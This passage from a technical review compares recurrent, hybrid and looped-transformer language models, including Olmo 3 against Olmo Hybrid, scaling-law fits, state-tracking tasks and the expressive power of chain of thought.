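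The recurrent models in *Kalman Delta Networks* show no such decline. They had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 4,000-token sequences, and all of them predicted Wikipedia text better with a limit of 32,000 tokens than with 4,000. The best model's perplexity fell from 15.04 to 14.67. But this doesn't prove that the models used text from more than 4,000 tokens back. If a test cuts articles into blocks, longer blocks lower perplexity on their own, because fewer tokens fall near the start of a block, where there is little context.

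At extreme lengths, failures can be obvious. *SANE* (2026) ran an RWKV model with 400 million parameters on a continuous stream of about 100 million tokens. The model's calculations overflowed after 20 million tokens, whereas versions with a correction for abnormal states processed the whole stream. Even for those versions, a finite perplexity shows only that the model is still working, not that it can use what it read at the beginning.

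A better test keeps the predicted text fixed and varies how much text comes before it. If a model predicts the same final 4,000 tokens better when it is given more preceding text, the improvement must come from the added text. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) applies this test to Gated DeltaNet and to a version with a larger state, both further trained on long texts. The larger-state version gained more from the extra context. The study also found that the ordinary Gated DeltaNet predicted early tokens better than a transformer but fell behind at around 10,000 tokens. All the models had already been trained on long texts, so unfamiliar length is an unlikely cause, and the limited size of the state is a more plausible one.

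## Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid: a matched comparison at seven billion parameters

Most of the controlled comparisons so far involved small networks or artificial tasks. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), allow a fairly controlled comparison at a size that people use. Olmo 3, the transformer, has 6.8 billion parameters, and Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion. Ai2 trained both on about six trillion tokens.

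### What changed between the two models

In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each token can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, which is called sliding-window attention. For Olmo Hybrid, Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. They kept full attention, which covers all the preceding text, in the remaining quarter. The comparison is therefore between recurrence and local attention, in models that both have some full-attention layers.

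Some training settings also changed. Olmo Hybrid used an improved data mix from the larger Olmo 3 32B, and its learning rate followed a standard smooth curve instead of a piecewise schedule. In mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, it used lightly filtered data and batches twice as large, and the final weights were merged from two separate runs. Better data could explain part of any improvement, although early runs with Olmo 3's original mix showed similar trends.

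### Scores before and after mid-training

Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, with 49% fewer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes the MMLU result as roughly twice the data efficiency. The same calculation gives about 1.5 times the data efficiency on web text. On six other benchmarks, the token savings ranged from 19% to 58%.

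The table gives scores in per cent. The last two tests played no part in the development of Olmo 3.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
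| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP (programming problems) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

The hybrid's largest and most consistent gains are on multiple-choice questions. Surprisingly, it was worse at code after pretraining, even though following a program's variables is the usual example of a task that needs state tracking. After mid-training, it led by less than a point on the main code tests and tied on LBPP. The changes to mid-training may have helped it catch up.

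Olmo Hybrid also trained more smoothly. Merrill and colleagues counted how often the size of the gradient jumped at least six standard deviations from its recent average. These spikes became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained, but stayed rare in the hybrid.

### Two changes in one long-context score

After mid-training, both models trained on longer texts, with slightly different recipes. Olmo Hybrid trained on 100 billion tokens in this stage. Olmo 3 used YaRN to adjust its rotary encodings. Merrill and colleagues tried both YaRN and DroPE on the hybrid. DroPE removes the rotary encodings, so the model gets token order only from the causal mask and the recurrent layers. The table shows RULER scores by text length.

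| Model | Method | 4k tokens | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

The headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens is for the hybrid with DroPE over the transformer with YaRN. When both models use YaRN, the gain is 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points come from switching the hybrid's context-extension method to DroPE, and without a score for Olmo 3 with DroPE, it is unclear how much the transformer would gain from the same switch. Even the 6.0 points are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports Olmo 3's score at this length as 67.8 instead of 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer is ahead by three points.

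### State-based recall

Combining two kinds of layer could do more than add up their separate abilities. Merrill and colleagues show this with a task they call state-based recall, in which a program swaps pointers into a list and then looks up one entry:

```
bits = [0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0]
a, b, c, d, e = 4, 1, 6, 2, 7
a, c = c, a
a, b = b, a
assert bits[a] == _
```

After the first swap a is 6, and after the second it is 1. The list is indexed from zero, and the entry at index 1 is 1, so the answer is 1.

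A hybrid can solve the task by using either recurrence or attention first. Its recurrent layers can follow the swaps to find that a is 1, and an attention layer can then look up that entry. Alternatively, attention can first replace the five pointers with the bits they point to, here 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the recurrent layers can then swap the bits. Both orders give the right answer for any number of swaps and any length of list.

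Neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can do this alone at every input length. A transformer of fixed depth can't track the swaps unless TC0 equals NC1. A recurrent network can't store the list, because a list of n entries takes n bits and its state in the proof is limited to O(log n) bits.

A hybrid can also solve every problem in NC1, including those that don't look like swaps followed by a lookup, if the input ends with enough blank tokens to serve as working space. For example, it can work out whether a nested formula of "and" and "or" is true. The attention layers rewrite the formula as a series of swaps among five objects, as in Barrington's proof, and the recurrent layers carry out the swaps. Whether a hybrid could do this without the blank tokens is an open question.

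To test the theory, Merrill and colleagues trained small four-layer models on programs like the one above. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The table gives percentage accuracy at the hardest setting for the best of 10 to 20 runs. "Extended" means the recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues, which they need to swap two entries.

| Task | Chance | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, extended | Gated DeltaNet, original | Hybrid, extended | Hybrid, original |
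|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 variable updates | 20 | 23 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Recall from 128 bits | 50 | 96 | 68 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| 128 swaps, then recall from 128 bits | 50 | 54 | 64 | 57 | 100 | 57 |

Only the extended hybrid solved all three tasks. On the two tasks with updates, it trained on lengths up to 64 and also worked at twice that length. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid still had perfect recall but lost its advantage wherever it had to track swaps.

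These results match the theory's predictions, but the theory probably doesn't explain the failures. The transformer scored only 51% after four updates, although two rounds of merging are enough for four updates and the network had four layers. The recurrent network failed at recalling a single bit out of 128, although its state of at least 16,000 numbers per layer had ample room for all of them. Both networks should have been large enough for their tasks, but training didn't find a solution.

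### The scaling laws

To compare the architectures with identical data and settings, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models with 60 million to one billion parameters. They measured the loss of each after five amounts of training, which gave 35 results per architecture, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A and B measure how much loss a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data add, respectively.

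When all five constants were free to vary, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the architectures, so Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22 and fitted the rest. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. If the other constants were equal, the hybrid's lower B would let it reach the same loss with about 44% fewer tokens.

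But the other constants in the same fit were not equal. The transformer had the lower irreducible loss E, about 1.55 compared with 1.58, although the intervals overlap. At seven billion parameters and six trillion tokens, both fitted formulas give a loss of about 2.15. The fit with the clearest evidence of data efficiency therefore fails to predict the hybrid's actual lead, a loss of 2.14 compared with the transformer's 2.17.

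The fit with free exponents predicts that lead correctly, and the projected savings also come from it. Under this fit, a transformer needs an estimated 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at one billion parameters, 1.7 times as many at seven billion and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The interval for the last figure runs from 0.7 to 5.8. Of the six sizes in the projection, only three billion has an interval that excludes a ratio of one, which would mean no saving. The hybrid's advantage was observed at seven billion parameters, but the claim that it grows with size rests on extrapolation.

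### Would tracking swaps help on an exam?

Few MMLU questions require following swaps, so it isn't obvious why a more expressive architecture should do better on them. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this model, predicting text consists of a huge number of small, separate tasks, most of them rare. A network learns each task suddenly, once it has trained on enough relevant examples, and these improvements add up to a smooth decline in loss.

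Merrill and colleagues also assume that a network needs more parameters and more examples to learn a task its architecture can't express, because it must approximate the task with something like a large lookup table. Suppose that one token in a billion depends on a certain task. A network that needs 1,000 relevant examples learns the task after a trillion tokens, while one that needs 10,000 has still not learned it after six trillion. Being able to express the task also helps the network learn unrelated tasks, because using fewer parameters on one task leaves more for the others.

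The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions largely contain the conclusion. If one architecture needs fewer resources for some tasks and no more for any other, its loss must be lower. The size of the benefit depends on how often ordinary text requires a computation that a transformer can't express, which the theory doesn't establish.

A better test is to remove the extra expressivity and see whether the benefit disappears. Merrill and colleagues trained variants without this expressivity at seven sizes. The table gives bits per byte (lower is better) on mathematics, code and question-answering tests at the two largest sizes.

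| Model | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, extended | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, original | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet only, extended | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet only, original | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.750 | 0.718 |

The hybrid's lower loss probably does not come from an ability to track swaps. Removing negative eigenvalues made no consistent difference to the loss, although it had ruined the small hybrids' ability to track swaps. The Mamba-2 hybrid also beat the transformer at every size except one billion parameters, even though Mamba-2 has the same TC0 limit as a transformer. After ordinary pretraining, Olmo Hybrid was at chance on StateBench's swaps.

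Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that Gated DeltaNet might be more expressive than a transformer even without negative eigenvalues, which nobody has ruled out, and that steadier training might explain part of the gain. The sizes in the table are also nominal. The extended hybrid in the 760-million column has 948 million parameters, so some of its lead there may come from being larger.

### Which tokens each model predicts better

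Average loss can't show where the hybrid's advantage comes from. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the probabilities that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid assigned to each actual next token in the same passages of prose, code and markup. It measures the gap as the hybrid's log probability minus Olmo 3's, so a gap of 0.04 means the hybrid gave the right token a probability about 4% higher than Olmo 3 did.

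On a fixed sample of texts the average gap was 0.032 in the hybrid's favour. It varied by type of token:

- **Content and function words.** The gap was 0.038 for nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words, and 0.024 for function words such as "the" and "of".
- **Brackets.** The hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in all seven kinds of text, though in old books the difference could be due to chance.
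- **Repetition.** On tokens that completed a run of five tokens from earlier in the passage, the gap was only 0.0025. It approached zero for longer runs.

Part of this pattern may reflect how hard the tokens are to predict. If both models are almost certain of the next token, neither can be much better than the other. After Li and Merrill controlled for difficulty, frequency and repetition, the difference between content and function words fell from 0.015 to 0.003, which was still distinguishable from zero. Together, the factors they measured explained only about 0.2% of the variation between individual tokens.

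Three artificial tests vary the distance between a cue and the token that depends on it, from 32 to 1,024 tokens. In the first, two people in a text have different roles, and the model must later choose the right pronoun for one of the roles. In the second, two people have different attributes, and the model must later identify who has one of them. The hybrid did better on both, and the transformer sometimes fell below chance on the second. In the third, the model must close a bracket or tag, and the transformer did better at every distance.

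Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers help the hybrid keep track of who and what a text is about. This is plausible, but the theory of state tracking doesn't predict it. The facts in the first two tests never change, so a model could answer by looking back at them, which attention is supposed to do well. All the distances also fit within Olmo 3's sliding window. The study doesn't identify which layers produce the advantage.

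A second pair of models casts more doubt on an explanation based on tracking updates. Li and Merrill repeated the analysis of real text on a transformer and a Mamba-2 hybrid from NVIDIA, each with about eight billion parameters, and found the same three patterns. These two models also differ in other ways, including normalisation and positional encoding. If the patterns have the same cause in both pairs, it must be something that Mamba-2 shares with Gated DeltaNet, so it cannot be the ability to swap two entries, which the two do not share.

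The method is most clearly useful for detecting weaknesses that don't show up in average loss. At one billion parameters, a transformer and a purely recurrent network had about the same overall loss late in training. The recurrent network was better on content words that did not repeat earlier text, but worse by 0.10 to 0.20 on repeated runs of five tokens. The hybrid did well on both. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) concludes that overall loss is too coarse a measure for comparing these architectures.

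### Equal compute at one billion parameters

In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, a study from Meta, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model with about one billion parameters, including the full-attention transformer that is missing from the Olmo comparison. They trained the models first on the same 60 billion tokens and then with the same amount of computation. The more efficient architectures could process 71 to 73 billion tokens with the computation the transformer used for 60 billion. One hybrid alternates attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, while the other runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side within some of its layers. The last column shows scores for summarising government reports after further training on that task.

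| Model | Loss, equal data | Loss, equal compute | Average accuracy, equal compute | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 2.750 | 2.750 | 52.0 | 20.6 |
| Mostly sliding-window attention | 2.741 | 2.724 | 53.8 | 18.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.758 | 2.736 | 53.5 | 13.1 |
| Hybrid, separate layers | 2.735 | 2.716 | 54.0 | 19.6 |
| Hybrid, side by side | 2.728 | 2.709 | 54.9 | 20.8 |

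The two hybrids have the lowest losses in both comparisons. At equal compute, the hybrid with separate layers has a loss 0.034 lower than the transformer's but only 0.008 lower than the sliding-window model's, so most of its gain over full attention is available without recurrence. Olmo Hybrid's lead over a sliding-window model was larger, about 0.03, perhaps because Gated DeltaNet is a better recurrent layer than Mamba-2 or because the training data differed.

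The models differ more in summary quality than in loss. Mamba-2 on its own was far behind, presumably because a summary draws on details from throughout a document. Having two attention layers out of 13 closed most of the gap.

The hybrids also handled longer texts better than either of the architectures they combine. All the models trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, and beyond that length the transformer almost entirely lost its ability to find a number hidden in the text. Mamba-2 and the sliding-window model continued to predict text well but often missed numbers far from the end. The hybrids found the number in texts up to about 1.5 times the training length.

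The two groups disagree on how much attention is best. Bae and colleagues got the lowest loss with equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers, but recommend making about one layer in six attention as a compromise with speed. At their largest model size, Merrill and colleagues got the best results with one attention layer in four, and slightly worse results with equal numbers. Bae and colleagues also found that the position of the attention layers matters. A hybrid with an attention layer at the very front did worse than a model with only one type of layer.

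### When attention learns a shortcut first

A hybrid may not learn a good recurrent solution even when it can represent one. In *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids*, Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) combined LSTMs with attention in several ways and trained them on lists of up to 25 key-value pairs. The networks had to output the sum of all the values modulo 10, then the value paired with a given key.

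The effect of attention is easiest to see when the sum is the only task. The table gives accuracy in per cent; chance accuracy is 10%.

| Network | 25 pairs | 30 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 98 | 51 | 10 |
| LSTM, then attention | 100 | 63 | 10 |
| Attention, then LSTM | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| LSTM and attention in parallel | 99 | 11 | 10 |

The LSTM alone extrapolates perfectly, but adding attention destroyed this ability in every arrangement, even though a hybrid could simply pass on the LSTM's result unchanged. Phan and colleagues conclude that attention learns a shortcut that fits the training lengths, so training no longer pushes the LSTM to learn the general rule.

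Their remedy is to switch attention off for the first 1,500 rounds of about 16,000 examples each, while the LSTM learns to keep the running sum. They then switch attention on, and it learns the lookup. With this schedule, hybrids scored above 90% on both tasks together at three times the training length. Accuracy dropped at 100 pairs, where attention spreads too thinly to find the right key.

This result challenges the advice to make an architecture as expressive as possible and trust training to find a simple solution. The hybrids could express everything the LSTM could, but training still led them to a worse rule. Hybrids do not always learn shortcuts, however. The small hybrid of Merrill and colleagues generalised to twice the training length on the swap task without delayed training, and Gated DeltaNet hybrids were nearly perfect on 64,000 increments in StateBench. In the swap task, this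 is probably because attention alone could hardly fit even the short programs, so it offered no easy shortcut. Phan and colleagues tested only small networks, and it is unknown whether their method would help a language model.

### One nonlinear layer

All the large hybrids above use linear recurrence, because nonlinear layers are slow to train. But a seven-billion-parameter hybrid using M²RNN, Mishra and colleagues' nonlinear RNN with a matrix state, had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 lower than that of an equivalent Gated DeltaNet hybrid, with a recurrent state a third of the size. The M²RNN hybrid is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token.

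Mishra and colleagues also tried replacing just one recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with M²RNN. Accuracy rose about as much as when they replaced all the recurrent layers, and training was hardly slower. Scores on LongBench, a set of tests with long documents, rose by up to eight points. The new layer also differs from Gated DeltaNet in its gates and the size of its state, so the gain can't be attributed to nonlinearity alone. If the result holds at larger scales, slow training is a much weaker reason to leave out nonlinear RNNs.

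### Hybrids in released models

By March 2026, Ai2 had listed Samba, Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 as recent hybrids, and Bae and colleagues add Jamba, Hunyuan-TurboS and IBM's Granite 4.0. These models differ widely in how much attention they keep. The table includes RULER scores from Merrill and colleagues' tests. A dash means they did not test the model at that length.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Recurrent layers | Attention | RULER, 64k |
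|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 6 trillion | Gated DeltaNet | 25% of layers | 85.0 |
| Kimi Linear | 48 billion, 3 active | 6 trillion | KDA | 25% of layers | 90.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion, 3 active | 25 trillion | Mamba-2 | 15% of layers | 85.9 |
| Nemotron-H | 8 billion | 15 trillion | Mamba-2 | 8% of layers | – |
| Falcon-H1 | 7 billion | 12 trillion | Mamba-2 | in every layer, beside Mamba-2 | 77.2 |

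These models were trained on different data, which can matter more than the architecture. Qwen 3, a transformer with eight billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, scores 46.2 on the code tests, compared with 32.4 for Olmo Hybrid. The drawback of leaving out attention entirely is more obvious. Falcon Mamba is purely recurrent, about the same size as Olmo Hybrid, and trained on about as many tokens. Its RULER score is 68.2 at 4,000 tokens, 4.7 at 32,000 and zero at 64,000.

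## Giving transformers more sequential steps: reused layers and written reasoning

A hybrid gets its recurrence from a different kind of layer, but a transformer can also become recurrent by reusing its own layers. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before it answers. Chain of thought has a similar effect, because each token the model writes goes back through all the layers. Either way, the number of serial steps can grow with the problem. A three-layer transformer normally performs three serial steps. If it loops 20 times, it performs 60, and if it writes 20 tokens, the last one can depend on 60 steps.

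A looped transformer passes a full vector for every position to the next iteration but keeps only the latest version. Chain of thought passes on one token per step, which carries much less information, but every token stays in the text, where later steps can attend to it.

### Looping over depth

In the design of Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, the activations follow

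h₀ = 0, hₜ₊₁ = B(hₜ + e)

B is a small stack of transformer layers, and e is the embedded input, which the model adds again in every loop. The formula resembles a recurrent network's, but t counts loops rather than tokens, and every loop can attend to all positions.

Parity shows how looping can replace a deep stack. Suppose each loop moves the input one place to the right and combines the digit that arrives at the answer position with a running result. For 1011, the digits arrive from last to first as 1, 1, 0, 1, and the running result goes 1, 0, 0, 1. However long the string is, each loop only needs to look back one position.

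Fan and colleagues trained the model without these intermediate results, on strings of fewer than 20 digits, and required the right answer after as many loops as there were digits. The same layers had to finish a five-digit problem on the fifth loop and a six-digit problem on the sixth, which favours a step that the model can repeat. The looped model was nearly perfect on parity at more than 40 digits. It also copied and added binary numbers almost perfectly at ten digits beyond the training length, where ordinary transformers with 20 times as many layers as B failed. Giving the ordinary transformers extra "pause" tokens, which add parallel computation but no serial steps, helped much less than looping.

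Training with this method requires knowing how many loops each problem needs. At test time, the model can stop at the loop where it is most confident. This works well when further loops leave the answer unchanged, as in addition, but less well for single problems in tasks where the answer keeps changing.

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, tried to make the network learn when to stop at each position. On questions about short stories, their looped model averaged 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. But *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that the learned number of steps barely grew on problems deeper than those in training. In a task that asked whether one node of a graph could be reached from another, a model that learned when to stop fell to chance accuracy from eight hops onward.

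Dehghani and colleagues also trained models on 40-digit strings and tested them on 400-digit strings. Their own model copied 91% of the digits correctly, compared with 53% for an ordinary transformer and 45% for an LSTM. But it copied only 35% of the strings without an error and got only 2% of the additions fully right.

### Following five balls

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested looping on a version of the five cups task. The models received the starting positions of five coloured balls and a list of swaps, and had to give the final arrangement. Training used lists of 2 to 10 swaps and gave no information about the intermediate arrangements. The looped models ran one loop per swap.

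The smallest looped model had one layer. The ordinary transformer closest to it in training computation had seven layers and used about 7% more. Both models solved every new problem with up to 10 swaps. The table gives the percentage of longer problems in which each model placed all five balls correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Layers | Width | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
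| Looped | 1 | 128 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Fixed depth | 7 | 128 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Looped | 4 | 256 | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Fixed depth | 12 | 256 | 38.1 | 0.0 |

On 40 to 80 swaps, every model was close to chance, with about one ball in five in the right place.

The loop's advantage probably comes from using the same weights at every step, which makes a reusable update easier to learn. A shortage of depth can't explain why the fixed-depth models did so badly, because seven layers could in principle handle about a hundred swaps by merging them in pairs.

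Making the loop deeper helped more than making it wider. On 20 to 40 swaps, a four-layer loop of width 128 scored 23.1% with 0.8 million parameters, while a one-layer loop of width 512 scored 15.1% with 3.7 million. The deeper loop also runs four layers per swap instead of one.

These results depend on how the input represents swaps and positions. In the "atomic" format, each swap is a single token. In the "template" format, it is a short sentence of several tokens, such as "Entity_0 and Entity_3 swapped balls." Jung and colleagues trained the one-layer looped model with both formats, each with and without sinusoidal positional encodings:

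| Format | Positional encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 | 20–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | none | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Atomic | sinusoidal | 100 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| Template | none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Template | sinusoidal | 100 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

With sinusoidal encodings, the looped model did worse on 11 to 19 swaps than the fixed-depth model did without them (18.0% against 28.1%). Looping lets a model repeat an update, but the update isn't reusable if it depends on positions not seen in training. When the swaps were written as template sentences instead of single tokens, almost nothing carried over to longer problems. This format puts the looped model at a disadvantage because its single layer also has to work out which words belong to which swap. Jung and colleagues did not report results for a loop with more than one layer on this format.

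Positional information isn't harmful in itself. A periodic encoding, which alternates between two position numbers for successive swaps, raised a six-layer loop's score from 19.3% to 27.3% on 20 to 40 swaps, although results varied too much across three runs to establish the difference. A period of five lowered the score to 2.9%.

Extra loops at test time helped a little. In one run of a two-layer model, using 1.25 loops per swap raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but using three loops per swap raised it only to 24.4%. Accuracy on 40 to 80 swaps stayed near chance throughout. Gated DeltaNet with the larger range of β tracked swaps up to about ten times its training length in StateBench, though the two tests differ in many ways.

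### Why long loops fail

The best looped model's update must become less reliable on longer problems, because a constant error rate cannot explain its drop in accuracy from 99.4% at about 15 swaps to 35.1% at 20 to 40 swaps. If each update fails with probability p, a run of K updates is entirely correct with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The 99.4% accuracy at about 15 swaps therefore implies an error rate of 0.04% per swap, which would still leave the model 99% accurate at 30 swaps.

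*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports such a decline inside looped transformers. In the main task, models start from an entity in a graph and follow a list of relations, for example to find the employer of someone's mother. Training covered lists of up to 11 relations, or hops. In a model built like that of Fan and colleagues, one position at the end of the input holds the current entity, and in each loop the model selects the next relation and applies it. When the researchers replaced the stored entity with one from another problem, the model applied the next relation to the replacement, even beyond 11 hops.

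The activations for each relation also indicate whether the model has already used it. Liang and colleagues gave the 14th relation the activations it would normally have after use, and the model's accuracy on that hop fell to 9.4%. When they added back the average difference between the activations of unused and used relations, accuracy returned to 93.8%.

Both mechanisms weaken on long inputs. With 30 tokens, the model got only 5.5% of hops 12 to 19 right. Inserting the stored entity's activations from a run on the first 20 tokens of the same problem raised accuracy to 83.6%. The signal for unused relations stayed strong up to about the 15th relation but had lost two thirds of its strength by the 23rd. The model also had no reliable way to recover after a mistake.

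A second looped model receives the input only once and is trained with varying numbers of loops. It stores successive entities at successive positions. Further loops can make a stored entity almost useless for the next hop, even though it remains easy to decode.

Correct answers on long problems don't prove that a looped model follows every step. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, each step multiplies a number by a given factor and adds 1, modulo M. If M is 10 and the factors are 4 and then 5, the result is 6 whatever the starting number, so a model can ignore everything before those two steps. With a prime modulus, no two nonzero factors have this effect. The model built like Fan and colleagues' extrapolated for all the composite moduli tested but for only one of the three primes. With modulus 50, its early intermediate values were hard to find in its activations.

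### Merging tokens in a tree

Running one loop per swap takes a lot of computation on long inputs. The log-depth recurrent unit of Pert and colleagues, which was perfect on most of the regular tasks described earlier, needs far fewer rounds because it merges tokens in pairs. It uses the same learned operation in every round. A small network calculates gates that control how much of each of the two vectors to keep, and the operation adds the gated vectors after a linear transformation. Every token goes through the same number of rounds, unlike in an ordinary recurrent network.

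For this to work at new lengths, the operation should be associative, meaning that (a ∘ b) ∘ c equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). An associative operation gives the same result however a longer string is divided into pairs. Swaps are associative because, as long as their order stays the same, combining the first two and then adding the third gives the same result as combining the last two first. Pert and colleagues' operation is only approximately associative, but its design and initial weights favour associativity.

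Associativity alone isn't enough. The learned operation scored 100% on both modular arithmetic and even pairs, while a plain sum of the two vectors, which is associative, scored 33% and 52%, presumably because a sum ignores order.

Its three imperfect results were on brackets nested up to 6, 8 and 12 deep. Training strings of up to 40 symbols rarely contained some of the combinations that the operation had to learn. Training on strings of up to 60 symbols for the first task and 100 for the other two raised accuracy to at least 99.9%. The network did less well on ListOps, a test with nested operations such as taking the maximum of a list. In the hardest setting it averaged 49%, against 53% for the best tree-structured network and 42% for the best transformer, and every model's accuracy fell on longer inputs. The network gives one label for a whole sequence, and Pert and colleagues have not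 yet adapted it to next-token prediction.

### What written steps add to a transformer

With chain of thought, a transformer can also track the five cups through any number of swaps. The model writes the full arrangement after each swap, for example CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough to compute it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero. Once the model has written an intermediate result as a token, the next pass can start from it without computing it again.

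The gain depends on the number of written steps. The table summarises results collected in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) for logarithmic precision and an input of n tokens. The middle two rows assume the idealised hard attention described earlier.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| Up to about log n | only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | every linear-time function, and only problems solvable in time proportional to n² |
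| Polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | anything a Turing machine can compute |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that transformers can recognise every regular language if the number of reasoning steps grows linearly with the input length. This is enough to track the state of any finite-state system.

The proofs use the written text as the memory of a Turing machine. At each step, the transformer writes the machine's new state, the symbol it puts on the tape and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position, then uses attention, which is good at recall, to find the most recent step at which the machine was there and read what it wrote.

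As *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* notes, these proofs don't show whether a transformer can learn to use the steps effectively.

### Why recurrent networks gain less

A recurrent network can also write and read back intermediate steps, but everything it reads has to pass through the same fixed-size state, so the steps give it more time but no more memory. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that with enough steps, a linear RNN whose state has about log n bits, where n is the input length, can carry out any computation that needs only that much memory. But if the memory grows more slowly than the input, no amount of written reasoning lets the network look up an arbitrary earlier token once the input is long enough.

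The same limit affects problems that don't look like recall. One is deciding whether a graph is a tree, where exactly one path connects any two nodes. Wen and colleagues turn a string of bits into a graph with two hubs and one node per bit. They connect each node to the first hub if its bit is 0 and to the second if it is 1, then add an edge between nodes k and k + 1. If bits k and k + 1 are equal, both nodes are already connected to the same hub and the new edge closes a loop, but if the bits differ, it joins the two halves into a tree.

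If a network reads the last edge only at the end, its state before then must work for any value of k. The state must therefore record whether the bits in each neighbouring pair are equal, which takes almost as many bits as the original string. Anything the network writes afterwards comes from that state and the last edge, so it can't recover information that the state has lost. A transformer can instead write out a walk through the graph, looking up each next edge in the input.

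Adding a single attention layer to the end of a linear RNN removes the limit. Wen and colleagues prove that this hybrid can solve every problem in P if it writes out intermediate steps. Their proof uses the same Turing machine construction as the proof for transformers.

They also trained small models on graphs of 16, 32 and 64 nodes. Neither Mamba nor a transformer learned the task without written steps. Writing out steps improved both, but Mamba's accuracy still fell sharply as the graphs grew. Mamba with one attention layer performed about as well as the transformer. The proof probably doesn't explain Mamba's failure at these sizes. A tree with 64 nodes has 63 edges, and listing both ends of each takes 756 bits, which would fit in 24 numbers of 32 bits. As with copying, training seems to have left much of the state's capacity unused.

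A test with ordinary text gave a similar result. Pretrained models with about 1.3 billion parameters answered questions using two relevant paragraphs mixed with up to six others. The recurrent model lost the most accuracy as the number of paragraphs grew, and a hybrid with four attention layers did considerably better. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all the models stayed stable, so length alone did not cause the losses.

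### Written steps on longer problems

A model that learns to write out steps on short inputs may still fail on longer ones, as Ebrahimi and colleagues found with running totals. Fan and colleagues also cite work in which transformers that wrote out their additions failed on longer sums. They argue that written steps help only if each step is an operation that generalises to longer inputs. Steps that require complicated indexing can make generalisation worse.

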